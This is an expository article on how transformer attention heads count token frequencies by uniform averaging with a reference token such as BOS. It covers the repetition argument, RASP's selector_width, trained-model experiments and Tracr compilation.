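# Counting and frequency estimation by uniform attention in transformers

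## How an attention head averages over tokens

Counting by uniform attention is a method a transformer can use to determine how often something occurs in its input. An attention head combines information from many tokens by taking a weighted average. When the weights are equal, the average of a yes-or-no property is the proportion of tokens that have it. This proportion doesn't give the count, since 5% of a text's words may be "the" whether the text has a hundred words or a million. To get the count, the head also averages over one extra token that occurs a known number of times. This token's share of the average falls as the number of other tokens grows, so it indicates the text's length. Researchers have written the method down by hand, found it or something close to it in small networks trained to count, and looked for it in full-size language models.

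### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary of m entries. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of d numbers taken from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The original transformer, built for machine translation (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*), used d = 512 and an English-German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Attention by itself ignores token order, so the model usually adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position.

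Training determines what the numbers in an embedding mean, and individual numbers are rarely easy to interpret. They can be clearer in hand-built networks. For strings of 0s and 1s, Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, give each embedding one coordinate that equals 1 when the token is a 0 and another that equals 1 when the token is a 1. A coordinate that equals 1 if a statement holds and 0 if not is called an indicator, and most of the arithmetic of counting starts from indicators.

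After the embedding step, the model keeps one vector at each position and passes all of them through a stack of layers. Each layer changes a vector only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so a single number such as a proportion can occupy one direction while other directions represent the token's identity.

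Real models also rescale the vectors around each layer, a step called layer normalization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, omits this step from its notation because, for a fixed input, it does little more than multiply everything by one number.

### Queries, keys, values and the softmax

Attention heads make up the first of a layer's two parts, and they are the only components that carry information from one position to another. To update the vector at one position, a head multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector of every token in the input by a second learned matrix to get that token's key, and by a third to get its value. The attention score s_j is the dot product of the query with the key of token j (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up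 the results), divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores make the gradients too small for the network to learn from.

The softmax function then turns the scores for the N tokens into attention weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_N))

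Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights add up to 1. The ratio between two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the weights. Only the differences between scores matter.

The head's output at the chosen position is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

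output = a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + … + a_N·v_N

Since the weights are positive and sum to 1, this is a weighted average. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states as a proposition that the output is a convex combination of the values, so it cannot lie outside their convex hull. If every value is a number between 0 and 1, the output is too, regardless of the input's length. Another learned matrix maps the output back to d dimensions, and the head adds the result to the residual stream. That matrix can enlarge the average, but by the same factor for every input.

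Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging reduces "effective resolution", and they countered this by running eight heads in parallel, each with 64 dimensions. This gives the model more averages to work with, though each head's output is still an average. Barez and colleagues mention two later variants, grouped-query attention in Llama 3 and multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek-V3, which change how a model produces or stores keys and values but keep the softmax and the weighted sum.

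Elhage and colleagues observe that a head's queries and keys determine which tokens it takes information from, while its values separately determine what information it takes. This separation matters for counting because it lets a head spread its weights evenly over a set of tokens and average whatever property the value matrix extracts from them.

### The MLP, the causal mask and the BOS token

The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that Vaswani and colleagues write as

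MLP(x) = max(0, x·W_1 + b_1)·W_2 + b_2

Here x is the residual stream vector at one position, W_1 and W_2 are learned matrices, and b_1 and b_2 are learned vectors. In their model, W_1 expands 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum replaces negative numbers with zero, and W_2 reduces the result back to 512. The maximum makes the MLP nonlinear. For example, a hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ − 0.5), where x₁ is one entry of x, outputs zero until x₁ exceeds 0.5, which is a first step toward a threshold test.

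An attention head can bring in information from other positions, but only by averaging. The MLP applies the same function at each position separately, using only the vector already there, but it can compute almost any function of that vector. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) cites a 1989 result by Hornik and colleagues that a large enough MLP can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as one likes. The theorem gives no bound on the size needed.

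Language models that generate text predict each token from the tokens before it, and a head that averaged over later tokens would reveal the answer during training. The causal mask prevents this by setting the attention score of every token to the right of the current position to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so those tokens get no weight and the remaining weights still sum to 1. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) includes the mask in its formula by summing only over positions up to the current one. Under a causal mask, a head at the *n*th token therefore averages over *n* tokens. Encoders, the transformers that process a finished text all at once, have no such mask, and much of the theory of counting concerns them.

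Many models also put a special symbol, the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, in front of every input. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, a study of one-layer networks that count, write it as a dollar sign and note that it lengthens a sequence of L tokens to L + 1. The symbol carries no content, but it is useful because it occurs exactly once, always at the start, where every later position can attend to it even under a causal mask. In a causal model the BOS token can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer does not depend on the text that follows.

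### Two routes to uniform attention

Uniform attention means equal attention weight on every token in some chosen set and nearly none outside it. If the set is the whole input, the head only needs to give every token the same score. *The Transformer Cookbook*, a 2025 collection of hand-built transformer components, gets equal scores by setting the query and key matrices to zero, as do Chiang and Cholak. Every score is then 0, so the softmax gives each of the N tokens a weight of 1/N. With a causal mask, each position averages over itself and the tokens before it.

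Training can also produce heads of this sort. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) studies a transformer trained on transitive inference, the task of concluding from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C. Across 1,000 examples, the paper measures how far the model's attention weights are from perfectly even, using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The distance was very close to zero at every position. Even weights were the favourable solution for that task, so the result gives no reason to expect them in general.

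A head can also average over the matching tokens alone, for example over all copies of the token at the current position. Weiss and colleagues describe the pattern of scores this takes: strongly negative for every pair the head should ignore, and higher, similar scores for the pairs it should select. Suppose c of the N tokens match, all with the same score, and all the others score lower by a gap g. Only differences count, so one can set the matching scores to 0 and the rest to −g, and the softmax formula gives each matching token the weight

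1 / (c + (N − c)·exp(−g))

When g is 0, this weight is 1/N, which gives the average over all tokens. As g grows, the second term in the denominator approaches 0 and the weight approaches 1/c. Theorists often study this limit directly. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) uses average-hard attention, which divides all the weight evenly among the highest-scoring tokens and gives the others zero. The paper acknowledges that typical transformers do not follow this rule.

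How far real heads fall short depends on the gap and the length of the input. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026) shows that when a single token among n has the top score, the weight that leaks to the others is at most (n − 1)·exp(−g), where g is the gap. A gap of 11.5 is enough to hold the leak to 1% for 1,001 tokens, and a gap of 18.4 is enough for 1,000,001. A text a thousand times longer needs a gap only about 7 points larger, but a head whose gap is fixed after training will leak more as inputs lengthen.

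Such a gap requires large numbers in the query and key matrices. For example, a vocabulary of at most 64 tokens can have perpendicular keys of length 1 in a 64-dimensional head, with each token's query equal to its key. The dot product is then 1 for two copies of the same token and 0 for two different tokens, and dividing by the square root of 64 leaves a gap of 1/8. A matching token gets only about 13% more weight than any other. Scaling queries and keys by a common factor multiplies the scores by the square of that factor, as *Sessa* points out, so a factor of about 9.6 raises the gap to 11.5. The matching tokens must also have nearly equal scores to get even weights. If two of them differ in score by 0.1, one gets about 10% more weight than the other.

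*Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) describes a trained model in which some heads select tokens by tag. Every token in the task has a tag, and each query has to draw on 5,000 context tokens, about half of which share its tag. Two of the model's four heads put essentially all their weight on the same-tag tokens, an average of about 0.0004 per token, compared with 0.0002 if the weight were spread evenly over the whole context. A third head put more weight on tokens with the opposite tag, and the fourth treated both groups almost alike. Any head that puts all its weight on 2,500 tokens averages 0.0004 per token, however unevenly it divides that weight, so these averages are good evidence that training produces selective heads but weak evidence that the heads weight the selected tokens uniformly.

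### Averaging "a b a a" by hand

Take the four-token input "a b a a", with no BOS token and no mask, and a head with zero query and key matrices. Let the value of each token be a single number, the indicator for "is this token an a?". The values are 1, 0, 1 and 1. All four scores are 0, so every weight is 1/4, and the output at each position is

1/4·1 + 1/4·0 + 1/4·1 + 1/4·1 = 3/4

Weiss and colleagues use the same calculation, the fraction of a's in the input, as one of their first example programs. With a causal mask, the outputs at the four positions would be 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, the proportion of a's up to and including each position.

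If three of the n tokens in an input are a's, a head that attends uniformly can compute the fraction of a's, 3/n, but not the count, 3. Chiang and Cholak encounter this problem when they build a transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Their first head should find k, the number of 1s, but it can only compute k/n "because attention always averages." The feed-forward network that Rumelhart and colleagues designed for the same task in 1986 gives every input symbol a weight of 1 and adds them up, which yields k directly, but each such network works only for strings of one length. An attention head accepts inputs of any length, but it divides the sum by n.

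Multiplying the head's output by 4 gives the right count for this example but can give the wrong count for inputs of other lengths. The input "a b a a a b a a" has six a's among eight tokens, so the head again returns 3/4, and multiplying by 4 gives 3 instead of 6. The MLP that follows cannot recover the length by itself, because it receives only the vector at its own position, and the head writes the same 3/4 there for both inputs. For the transformer to compute the count, that vector must also contain information about the length.

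## Why an average gives proportions, and how a reference token turns them into counts

A head that averages over every token returns 3/4 as the proportion of a's in both "a b a a" and "a b a a a b a a", because the second input is the first written twice. Adding layers or replacing the equal scores with learned ones doesn't help the model tell the two apart, as long as it has no information about positions, no causal mask and no token that occurs a fixed number of times.

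### The repetition argument

Suppose a transformer meets those three conditions. Two copies of the same token then start with the same vector, so any query gives them the same score, and they contribute the same value. Repeating the whole input k times makes the softmax denominator k times larger, so each copy of a token gets 1/k of the original's weight. Together, the k copies get the same weight as the original, so the head's output doesn't change.

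The rest of the layer preserves this equality because the MLP, the layer normalization and the addition to the residual stream each act on one position at a time. The same argument applies to every later layer, so at the end each copy of a token has the vector that the token had in the unrepeated input. A model that computes its answer from one of these vectors, or from their average, therefore gives the same answer for both inputs. The argument would not apply to a model that summed the final vectors over all positions, but a language model predicts the next token from the last vector alone.

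Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove this for strings of 0s and 1s, with "10" and "1100" as their example. Let A be the attention score between a 0 and another 0, and B the score between a 0 and a 1. In a string with n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, a head at a 0 gives the zeros a combined weight of

n₀·exp(A) / (n₀·exp(A) + n₁·exp(B)) = exp(A) / (exp(A) + (n₁/n₀)·exp(B))

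The right-hand side depends only on the ratio n₁/n₀. If exp(A) is 3 and exp(B) is 1, the total attention weight on the zeros is 3/(3 + 1) in "10" and 6/(6 + 2) in "1100", and both equal 3/4. The same reasoning applies to a head at a 1 and to every layer, so the two strings have identical representations even though one contains a single 1 and the other contains two.

This proof assumes no positional encodings and no causal mask. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes a narrower claim that needs only the first assumption. The task is to count how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. Writing the sequence twice doubles the correct answer, but a single layer without positional embeddings produces the same output at the last token. A causal mask makes no difference, because the last position can attend to the whole input either way.

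With a second layer, a masked model can distinguish some inputs that an unmasked one cannot. Take a causal head with equal scores, whose value is 1 for the token 1 and 0 for the token 0. It outputs 1 and 1/2 on "10", and 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 on "1100". The last outputs are equal, but a second head that averages all the outputs of the first gets 0.75 for "10" and about 0.79 for "1100".

The mask alone is not enough, however. In a string of one repeated symbol, every position averages over identical vectors, so the output is the same at every step no matter how many symbols came before. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) uses this fact to show that a transformer with only a causal mask cannot decide whether a string of a's has even length. Therefore no such network, of any size, can decide whether an arbitrary string has an even number of 1s,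 since the string might consist entirely of 1s.

Without positions or a mask, a transformer ignores the order of its input, so it can recognize only sets of strings that stay the same under reordering, as *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains. This doesn't prevent counting, since a count doesn't depend on order either. A stronger property, which *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) introduces as "proportion invariance", does prevent it. A transformer with this property cannot recognize the strings with an even number of a's, but it can recognize the strings with more a's than b's, because repeating the input multiplies both numbers by the same factor.

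More complicated conditions on counts follow the same rule. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that softmax transformers can express any combination of polynomial inequalities in the token counts. Repeating a string never changes whether it satisfies "the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the square of the number of c's". Repetition can change whether it satisfies "there are at least as many a's as the square of the number of b's", since "ab" does and "abab" doesn't. To decide the second condition, a transformer needs some information about absolute numbers.

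Softmax attention gives proportions instead of counts because it divides by the sum of the exponentials. Linear attention without normalization uses the dot products directly as weights, so its output is a sum. According to *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026), such a layer counts exactly, and the size of its parameters need not grow with the maximum length. A softmax layer with finite parameters can recover the count only after rounding, and the size of its parameters has to grow with the length. The standard transformer keeps the softmax, so any method for recovering counts has to work with a weighted average.

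### A token that occurs once

Put a BOS token in front of the input. Let a head give the BOS token and each of the c matching tokens the same score, and every other token a much lower one. Now c + 1 tokens share the attention evenly, and each gets a weight of 1/(c + 1). If the value is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for everything else, the head outputs

1·1/(c + 1) + c·0/(c + 1) = 1/(c + 1)

For "a b a a", a head that selects the a's now outputs 1/4, and for "a b a a a b a a" it outputs 1/7. Repeating the text doubles the number of a's but not the number of BOS tokens, so the factor of two no longer cancels. The output is the weight on the BOS token, which serves as a reference token, so the count is c = 1/output − 1. An MLP can approximate this function of a single number at a single position.

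The BOS token's score need not equal the others. If it is higher by ln λ, the BOS token has λ times the weight of one matching token, and the output becomes

λ / (λ + c)

which gives c = λ·(1/output − 1). The case λ = 1 is the even split. The table shows the output for λ = 1 and λ = 10.

| Matching tokens c | Output for λ = 1 | Output for λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 10/11 ≈ 0.909 |
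| 2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 10/12 ≈ 0.833 |
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 10/13 ≈ 0.769 |
| 10 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 10/20 = 0.500 |

Neighbouring counts give closer and closer outputs as c grows, so both λ and the numerical precision affect how far a network can count.

The reference token also handles the case of zero matches, as the row for c = 0 shows. Attention weights have to sum to 1 even when nothing matches, so without a BOS token the softmax would spread the weight over the non-matching tokens as if they all matched. With a BOS token, almost all the weight goes to that token, and an output of 1 means zero matches.

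Any attention weight on non-matching tokens inflates the count. If 3 of 1,000 tokens match and λ = 1, a score gap of 11.5 gives an apparent count of 3.01, and a gap of 5 gives about 9.7.

A head can also attend evenly to the whole input, including the BOS token. Suppose its values mark "a" tokens in one direction of the residual stream and the BOS token in another. For "a b a a" these directions hold 3/5 and 1/5, and for the doubled input they hold 6/9 and 1/9. Dividing the first number by the second gives the counts of "a", 3 and 6. The head's output therefore contains both the proportion of "a" tokens and the number needed to convert it into a count.

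### Tagged tokens, known lengths and positions

The reference can also be one of the tokens that the head counts. Yehudai and colleagues use this in a construction called CountAttend, which counts how often the last token appears in the sequence. The head gives a high score to every copy of that token, including the last token itself, so each of the c copies gets a weight of about 1/c. A positional embedding that is nonzero only at the last position tags that token's value vector. The tag therefore appears in the output with weight about 1/c, which the MLP inverts to recover c. If the last token is a 4 and the sequence contains two 4s, the tag has a weight of about 0.5.

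The count can't be zero in this scheme, since the last token always matches itself. But the tag only works for counting copies of the last token, because a head at a position that holds some other token gives the tagged token almost no weight. A BOS token can act as the reference for every position at once, which matters when the model has to output a count for each token in the sequence.

A model with access to the length N can recover the count c by multiplying the proportion c/N by N. If every input has the same length, training can build N into the weights as a constant. If lengths vary, the MLP has to multiply two numbers that both change from input to input, which it can only do approximately. Yehudai and colleagues point out that access to the length may make counting easier, but that it isn't necessary for answering questions about proportions.

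Under a causal mask, a transformer can use a BOS token to compute the length of the text so far. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a transformer without positional encodings can compute every token's position in its first layer. In their construction, one embedding coordinate is 1 for every token, and another is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for all others. The keys use the first coordinate, so all attention scores are equal, and each token gets a weight of 1/t at the t-th position, counting the BOS token as the first. The values use the second coordinate, so the output is 1/t, which a sufficiently wide MLP turns into t.

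For "a b a a" with a BOS token in front, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. These follow the formula 1/(c + 1) when every token after BOS, up to and including the current one, counts as a match. Position t is the number of tokens so far, including BOS, so c = t − 1 and the output is 1/t. Kazemnejad and colleagues also show that later layers can use these counts to measure distance. If the query at position t contains (1, −t) and the key at position i contains (i, 1), their dot product is i − t.

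The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, such as copying, addition and sorting, and tested them on inputs longer than those seen in training. The models without positional encodings ranked best on average. Their attention patterns were most similar to those of models that learn a score adjustment for each distance between tokens, and least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary position encodings. The comparison covered whole attention patterns, so it does not show whether any head computed 1/t as the proof describes.

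### Which reference tokens trained models use

Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, looked for the reference token directly. Their inputs are 512 tokens long and contain only 0s, 1s and square brackets. The brackets mark four regions, and the model has to count the 1s in each. The models are small, with one attention head in the encoder, which reads the sequence, and one in the decoder, which outputs the count for one region at a time. Most of the decoders had no MLP, so Golkar and colleagues could trace each token's contribution to the output.

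The best model had a causal mask, a BOS token and no positional encoding. In the encoder, each 1 attends only to the brackets before it. If it weights them evenly, the result gives the proportion of opening brackets, which is enough to identify the region. This proportion is 1 inside the first region, 2/3 inside the second, then 3/5 and 4/7, and it is always 1/2 between regions. The representations of the 1s matched this account, and those between regions collapsed onto a single point.

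The decoder then has to count. Its head attends to the 1s in the region in question and to the BOS token, and to almost nothing else. If the region contains n ones, the output before the final softmax is

n·a(1)·v(1) + a(BOS)·v(BOS)

where a(1) and a(BOS) are the attention weights of a single 1 and of the BOS token, and v(1) and v(BOS) are the vectors they contribute, with one entry per possible answer. As n grows, weight moves from the second vector to the first, and the peak of the resulting distribution moves to higher counts. Golkar and colleagues found that this formula closely reproduced the model's actual output, including a peak that widens as n increases. If the head attended only to the 1s, n·a(1) would always equal 1 and the output would be v(1) for any n.

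Other models reached high accuracy with different reference tokens. The best model without a BOS token used the four closing brackets, which contributed almost the same amount to the output as the BOS token did in the first model. Some models used the 0s, which make up about half of the sequence. Every training input had four regions and 512 tokens, so the number of closing brackets was constant and the number of 0s was nearly constant.

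Golkar and colleagues then tested the models on shorter sequences of 300 tokens and on sequences with three regions. The model that relied on closing brackets still worked on the shorter sequences but dropped to chance level with three regions. A model that relied on 0s failed on the shorter sequences but worked with three regions. The best model, which had a BOS token, worked in both tests.

The formula λ/(λ + c) predicts these failures if λ stands for the combined weight of all the reference tokens. If a network learned to recover the count c using one value of λ and that value then changes, its estimate will be the true count multiplied by the ratio of the old λ to the new one. With three closing brackets instead of four, a region with 10 ones would look like one with about 13. With roughly 150 zeros instead of 256, it would look like one with about 17. The evidence comes from small networks,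 with three training runs for each design. But each choice of reference implies a different failure, and Golkar and colleagues observed those failures, which makes their account more convincing than attention patterns alone would.

The positional encodings also affected the results. The head counted well when position had little influence on its scores, which uniform attention can explain. Learned absolute positions worked worse than none, and in the best such model the head favoured particular locations for no reason related to the task. ALiBi, an encoding that lowers a token's score with distance, worked better when its effect was weaker. Rotary encodings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, at different speeds in different dimensions. The best models with these encodings used the slowest dimensions, where position hardly changes the score, and they found good solutions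 more often than models with no encoding.

A network may not use a BOS token even when it has one. Golkar and colleagues also trained a version with an MLP in the decoder, and that model ignored its BOS token and used the closing brackets as its reference instead. When every training input has exactly four closing brackets, they are as reliable a reference as the BOS token, so training does not favor the BOS token, even though it would still work on inputs with a different number of closing brackets.

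## Selector width: counting as a programming operation

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language whose programs describe transformers. Weiss and colleagues made counting with a reference token a single operation in RASP, called `selector_width`. A programmer can use `selector_width` to get a count without thinking about attention weights, and can then use that count in a longer program.

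### The operations of RASP

A RASP program starts from two sequences. `tokens` holds the input text, and `indices` holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Everything the program computes from them is either another sequence, with one entry per position like the residual stream, or a table relating positions to each other. Weiss and colleagues modelled RASP on encoders, so each position can use the whole text unless the program restricts it.

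Elementwise operations compute a new entry at each position from the entries already there. For example, `indices + 1` adds 1 to every position number, and `tokens == "l"` is true wherever the letter is an l. These operations correspond to the MLP. RASP allows any elementwise function because a large enough MLP can approximate it.

The `select` operation takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a table with one row per query and one column per key. An entry is true if the condition holds for that key and query. This table, called a selector, corresponds to an attention pattern. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "key is less than query", the first row has one true entry, the second has two and the third has three.

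The `aggregate` operation takes a selector and a sequence of values. At each position, it averages the values whose columns are true in that position's row. With the selector just described and the values 10, 20 and 30, it returns 10, 15 and 20. This is uniform attention by definition, except when a row has no true entries. In that case `aggregate` returns a default value, normally 0, whereas softmax weights would still sum to 1.

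Weiss and colleagues use these correspondences to derive an architecture from a program. Each `aggregate` becomes an attention head in a layer after the ones that produce its inputs, and two `aggregate` operations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector. Elementwise operations go into the earliest MLP where their inputs are available. The resulting numbers of layers and heads are upper bounds on what the task requires, since another program might need fewer. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

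### Computing the width of a selector

The width of a selector at a position is the number of true entries in that position's row. If S[i][j] is true when position i selects position j, then `selector_width(S)` returns, at each position i,

w_i = the number of positions j for which S[i][j] is true

The width of a selector at a position is the number of positions it marks there, a whole number between 0 and the length of the sequence. The selector `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks, for each position, all positions that hold the same token, including the position itself. Its widths on "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which is the histogram of the word.

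Weiss and colleagues implement the operation using only `select`, `aggregate` and elementwise arithmetic. The program first creates a marker sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. It then makes two new selectors from S. The selector `or0` selects everything S selects, plus position 0 in every row. The selector `and0` selects only position 0, and only in the rows where S selects it.

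Averaging the marker over `or0` gives 1 divided by the width of `or0`, because every row contains position 0 exactly once. The program inverts this fraction to get the width of `or0` and subtracts 1 for the position it added. If S had already selected position 0, the subtraction removes a match. To correct for this, the program averages the marker over `and0` and adds the result, which is 1 if S had selected position 0 and the default value 0 if it had not.

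The table shows these steps for the first l and the h in "hello". The h is at position 0, so it needs the correction.

| Step | First l (position 2) | h (position 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with the same letter | 2, 3 | 0 |
| Positions in `or0` | 0, 2, 3 | 0 |
| Average of the marker over `or0` | 1/3 | 1 |
| Inverse | 3 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the marker over `and0` | 0 | 1 |
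| Width | 2 | 1 |

The program needs two heads because `or0` and `and0` are different selectors. Neither depends on the other's result, so both heads fit in one layer.

With a BOS token, one head is enough. Weiss and colleagues write this token as §, so the input becomes "§hello" and position 0 no longer holds a letter. No letter matches the BOS token, so subtracting 1 never removes a genuine match and the program can skip `and0`. For the first l, now at position 3, `or0` contains positions 0, 3 and 4, the average is 1/3 and the width is 2. For the h, `or0` contains positions 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 and the width is 1.

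RASP computes the length of the input in the same way, with a selector that covers all positions, but subtracts nothing because position 0 is part of the length.

Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why many heads in BERT, an encoder language model, attend to separator tokens. Other researchers had observed this pattern and guessed that heads attend to separators when they have nothing useful to do. A separator could also serve as a neutral token whose weight shows how many other tokens a head is attending to. Weiss and colleagues did not test this on BERT.

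### Histograms and double histograms

The histogram program consists of `selector_width` applied to the same-token selector. It compiles to one layer, with one head if the input has a BOS token and two heads if it doesn't.

The double histogram uses this result to count how many distinct tokens share each token's frequency. In "§aaabbccdef", only a occurs three times, b and c occur twice, and d, e and f occur once. The correct output is therefore 1 for each a, 2 for each b and c, and 3 for d, e and f.

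The program first computes the histogram, which gives 3 at each a, 2 at each b and c, and 1 at d, e and f. It also marks the first appearance of each letter by selecting the earlier positions with the same token and checking whether there are any. A final selector then matches each position with the first appearances of letters that have the same frequency, and its width is the answer. Without the restriction to first appearances, the count at each b would include all four positions that hold a b or a c.

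The first layer needs one head for the histogram and another for first appearances. The second layer needs one head, because the final selector compares frequencies that the first layer has computed. The program therefore uses two layers and three heads.

A program can also sort with `selector_width`. It counts how many tokens should come before each token, and a head in the next layer moves each token to the position given by its count.

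### Training transformers on the same tasks

To test whether these architectures are large enough, Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers for each task, using two learning rates and two rates of learning-rate decay. Each network had an embedding dimension of 256, trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 sequences, and was tested on another 1,000. The sequences were 0 to 100 tokens long, and the histogram tasks used random letters from an alphabet of 26. Accuracy is the share of output tokens the network predicts correctly.

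For histograms with a BOS token, the best one-layer, one-head network reached 100% accuracy. Its attention pattern also matched the program's, although training didn't reward this. On "§aabbaabb", the head attended from each position to the BOS token and to the copies of the current letter. This is good evidence that training can find the method in the simplest case. But Weiss and colleagues compared the patterns by looking at heat maps, which can't establish that the weights are exactly equal or that the MLP inverts them. The counts were also small, since a letter occurs about four times on average in a random sequence of 100 letters.

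Without a BOS token, the best network with one layer and two heads reached 99.97%, but its attention did not match the program. Two-head networks averaged 99.9%, and one-head networks averaged 91.9%. The drop supports the claim that the BOS token saves a head. It doesn't prove that one head cannot do the task, since a network may fail to learn a solution that exists. There are also other ways of counting in one layer that don't need a BOS token.

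The double histogram showed a larger drop. Networks with two layers of two heads averaged 99.0%, and the best reached 99.58%. The average fell to 73.5% with one head per layer and to 40.5% with one layer of two heads. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks with one layer of four heads and twice the embedding dimension, to check that removing a layer caused the drop and not just having fewer heads. These averaged 83.5%.

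The attention patterns of the double-histogram networks didn't match the program either. To test whether a transformer could use the program's patterns, Weiss and colleagues trained another network for 250 epochs with an added penalty, the squared difference between the network's attention weights and the program's, multiplied by 100 because the difference is small. This network reached 99.9% and closely reproduced the program's patterns. Gradient descent can therefore reach the intended solution when the training loss includes that solution's attention patterns.

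The sorting results show that a network does not necessarily use the program written for its task. The program needs two layers, but networks with a single layer averaged 99.0% accuracy, and 99.9% with twice as many heads. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the input. Weiss and colleagues think that these networks used the limited alphabet. An even average over the input contains the share of every symbol, from which the network can compute the symbol that belongs at each position. The networks still relied on frequencies, but not in the way that the program did.

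### Compiling counts into weights with Tracr

RASP's own tools give the layout of a transformer but not its weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that also produces the weights. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. It stores a variable either as a single number or as a one-hot vector, with one dimension per possible value and a 1 in the dimension of the current value. It then builds a head or an MLP for each operation and assigns them to layers. The result is a standard transformer without layer normalization.

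Tracr treats `selector_width` as a basic operation and compiles it to one attention layer and one MLP layer. The head gives a score of 1 to the BOS token and every selected token and 0 to all others, then multiplies these scores by 100. A non-selected token gets about 10⁻⁴³ times the weight of a selected one, so attention is nearly uniform over the selected tokens and BOS. For a selector of width w, the head outputs the attention weight on BOS, x = 1/(1 + w), and the MLP computes w = 1/x − 1.

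The programmer sets a maximum input length before compiling, so every value that x can take is known when Tracr compiles the program. The MLP divides the range of x into intervals around those values and outputs the right count for each interval. It also erases what the head wrote at the BOS position, because that number is not part of the answer.

In ordinary `aggregate` operations, the BOS token instead provides a default. It gets a score of 1/2, which becomes 50 after multiplication. If the head selects any other token, that token scores 100 and BOS gets almost no weight. If the head selects nothing, BOS has the highest score and gets nearly all the weight, which lets Tracr reproduce RASP's default value. Lindner and colleagues made the BOS token compulsory for this reason.

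The BOS token also avoids a difficulty with `or0`, which selects a position if either of two conditions holds. An attention head can't combine conditions this way in general. Adding the two scores gives 2 to a token that meets both conditions and 1 to a token that meets only one. When the scores are multiplied by 100, any tokens that scored 2 get all the attention weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other score matrix solves the problem when the two conditions depend on separate parts of the residual stream.

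Without a BOS token, the program miscounts the input "hah". The last h should select positions 0 and 2, but position 0 gets all the weight because it meets both conditions, holding an h and being the reference position. The head outputs 1 instead of 1/2, so the program returns a count of 1 instead of 2. A BOS token prevents this because it matches no letter, so no position meets both conditions for a letter's query. A model without a BOS token could use an earlier MLP to combine each token with its position into a single key, but this takes an additional layer. This difficulty may be part of why the networks that Weiss and colleagues trained without a BOS token didn't implement the two-head program.

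### Counting under a causal mask

Tracr can also compile programs for models with a causal mask, which removes all later positions from every selector. The head and the MLP stay the same, but the width counts only matches up to and including the current position. The histogram of "hello" becomes 1, 1, 1, 2, 1. The last copy of each letter still gets the full count.

Programs that reuse a count can give wrong answers after this change. In the double histogram, a masked model computes a count of 1 at every first appearance, because no earlier copy exists. At the final f in "§aaabbccdef", the final selector therefore selects six first appearances with a count of 1, and the program outputs 6 instead of 3. At the second c, the running count is 2, but no first appearance has that count, so the program outputs 0. Lindner and colleagues note that programs written for encoders generally need changes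 to work with a causal mask.

### Compiled solutions and learned solutions

A compiled network is proof that certain weights carry out a given algorithm. Tracr compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had described, though some programs needed rewriting first. The compiled networks are also useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers already know how each network computes its answer. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a minimum requirement, since compiled networks are simpler than trained ones.

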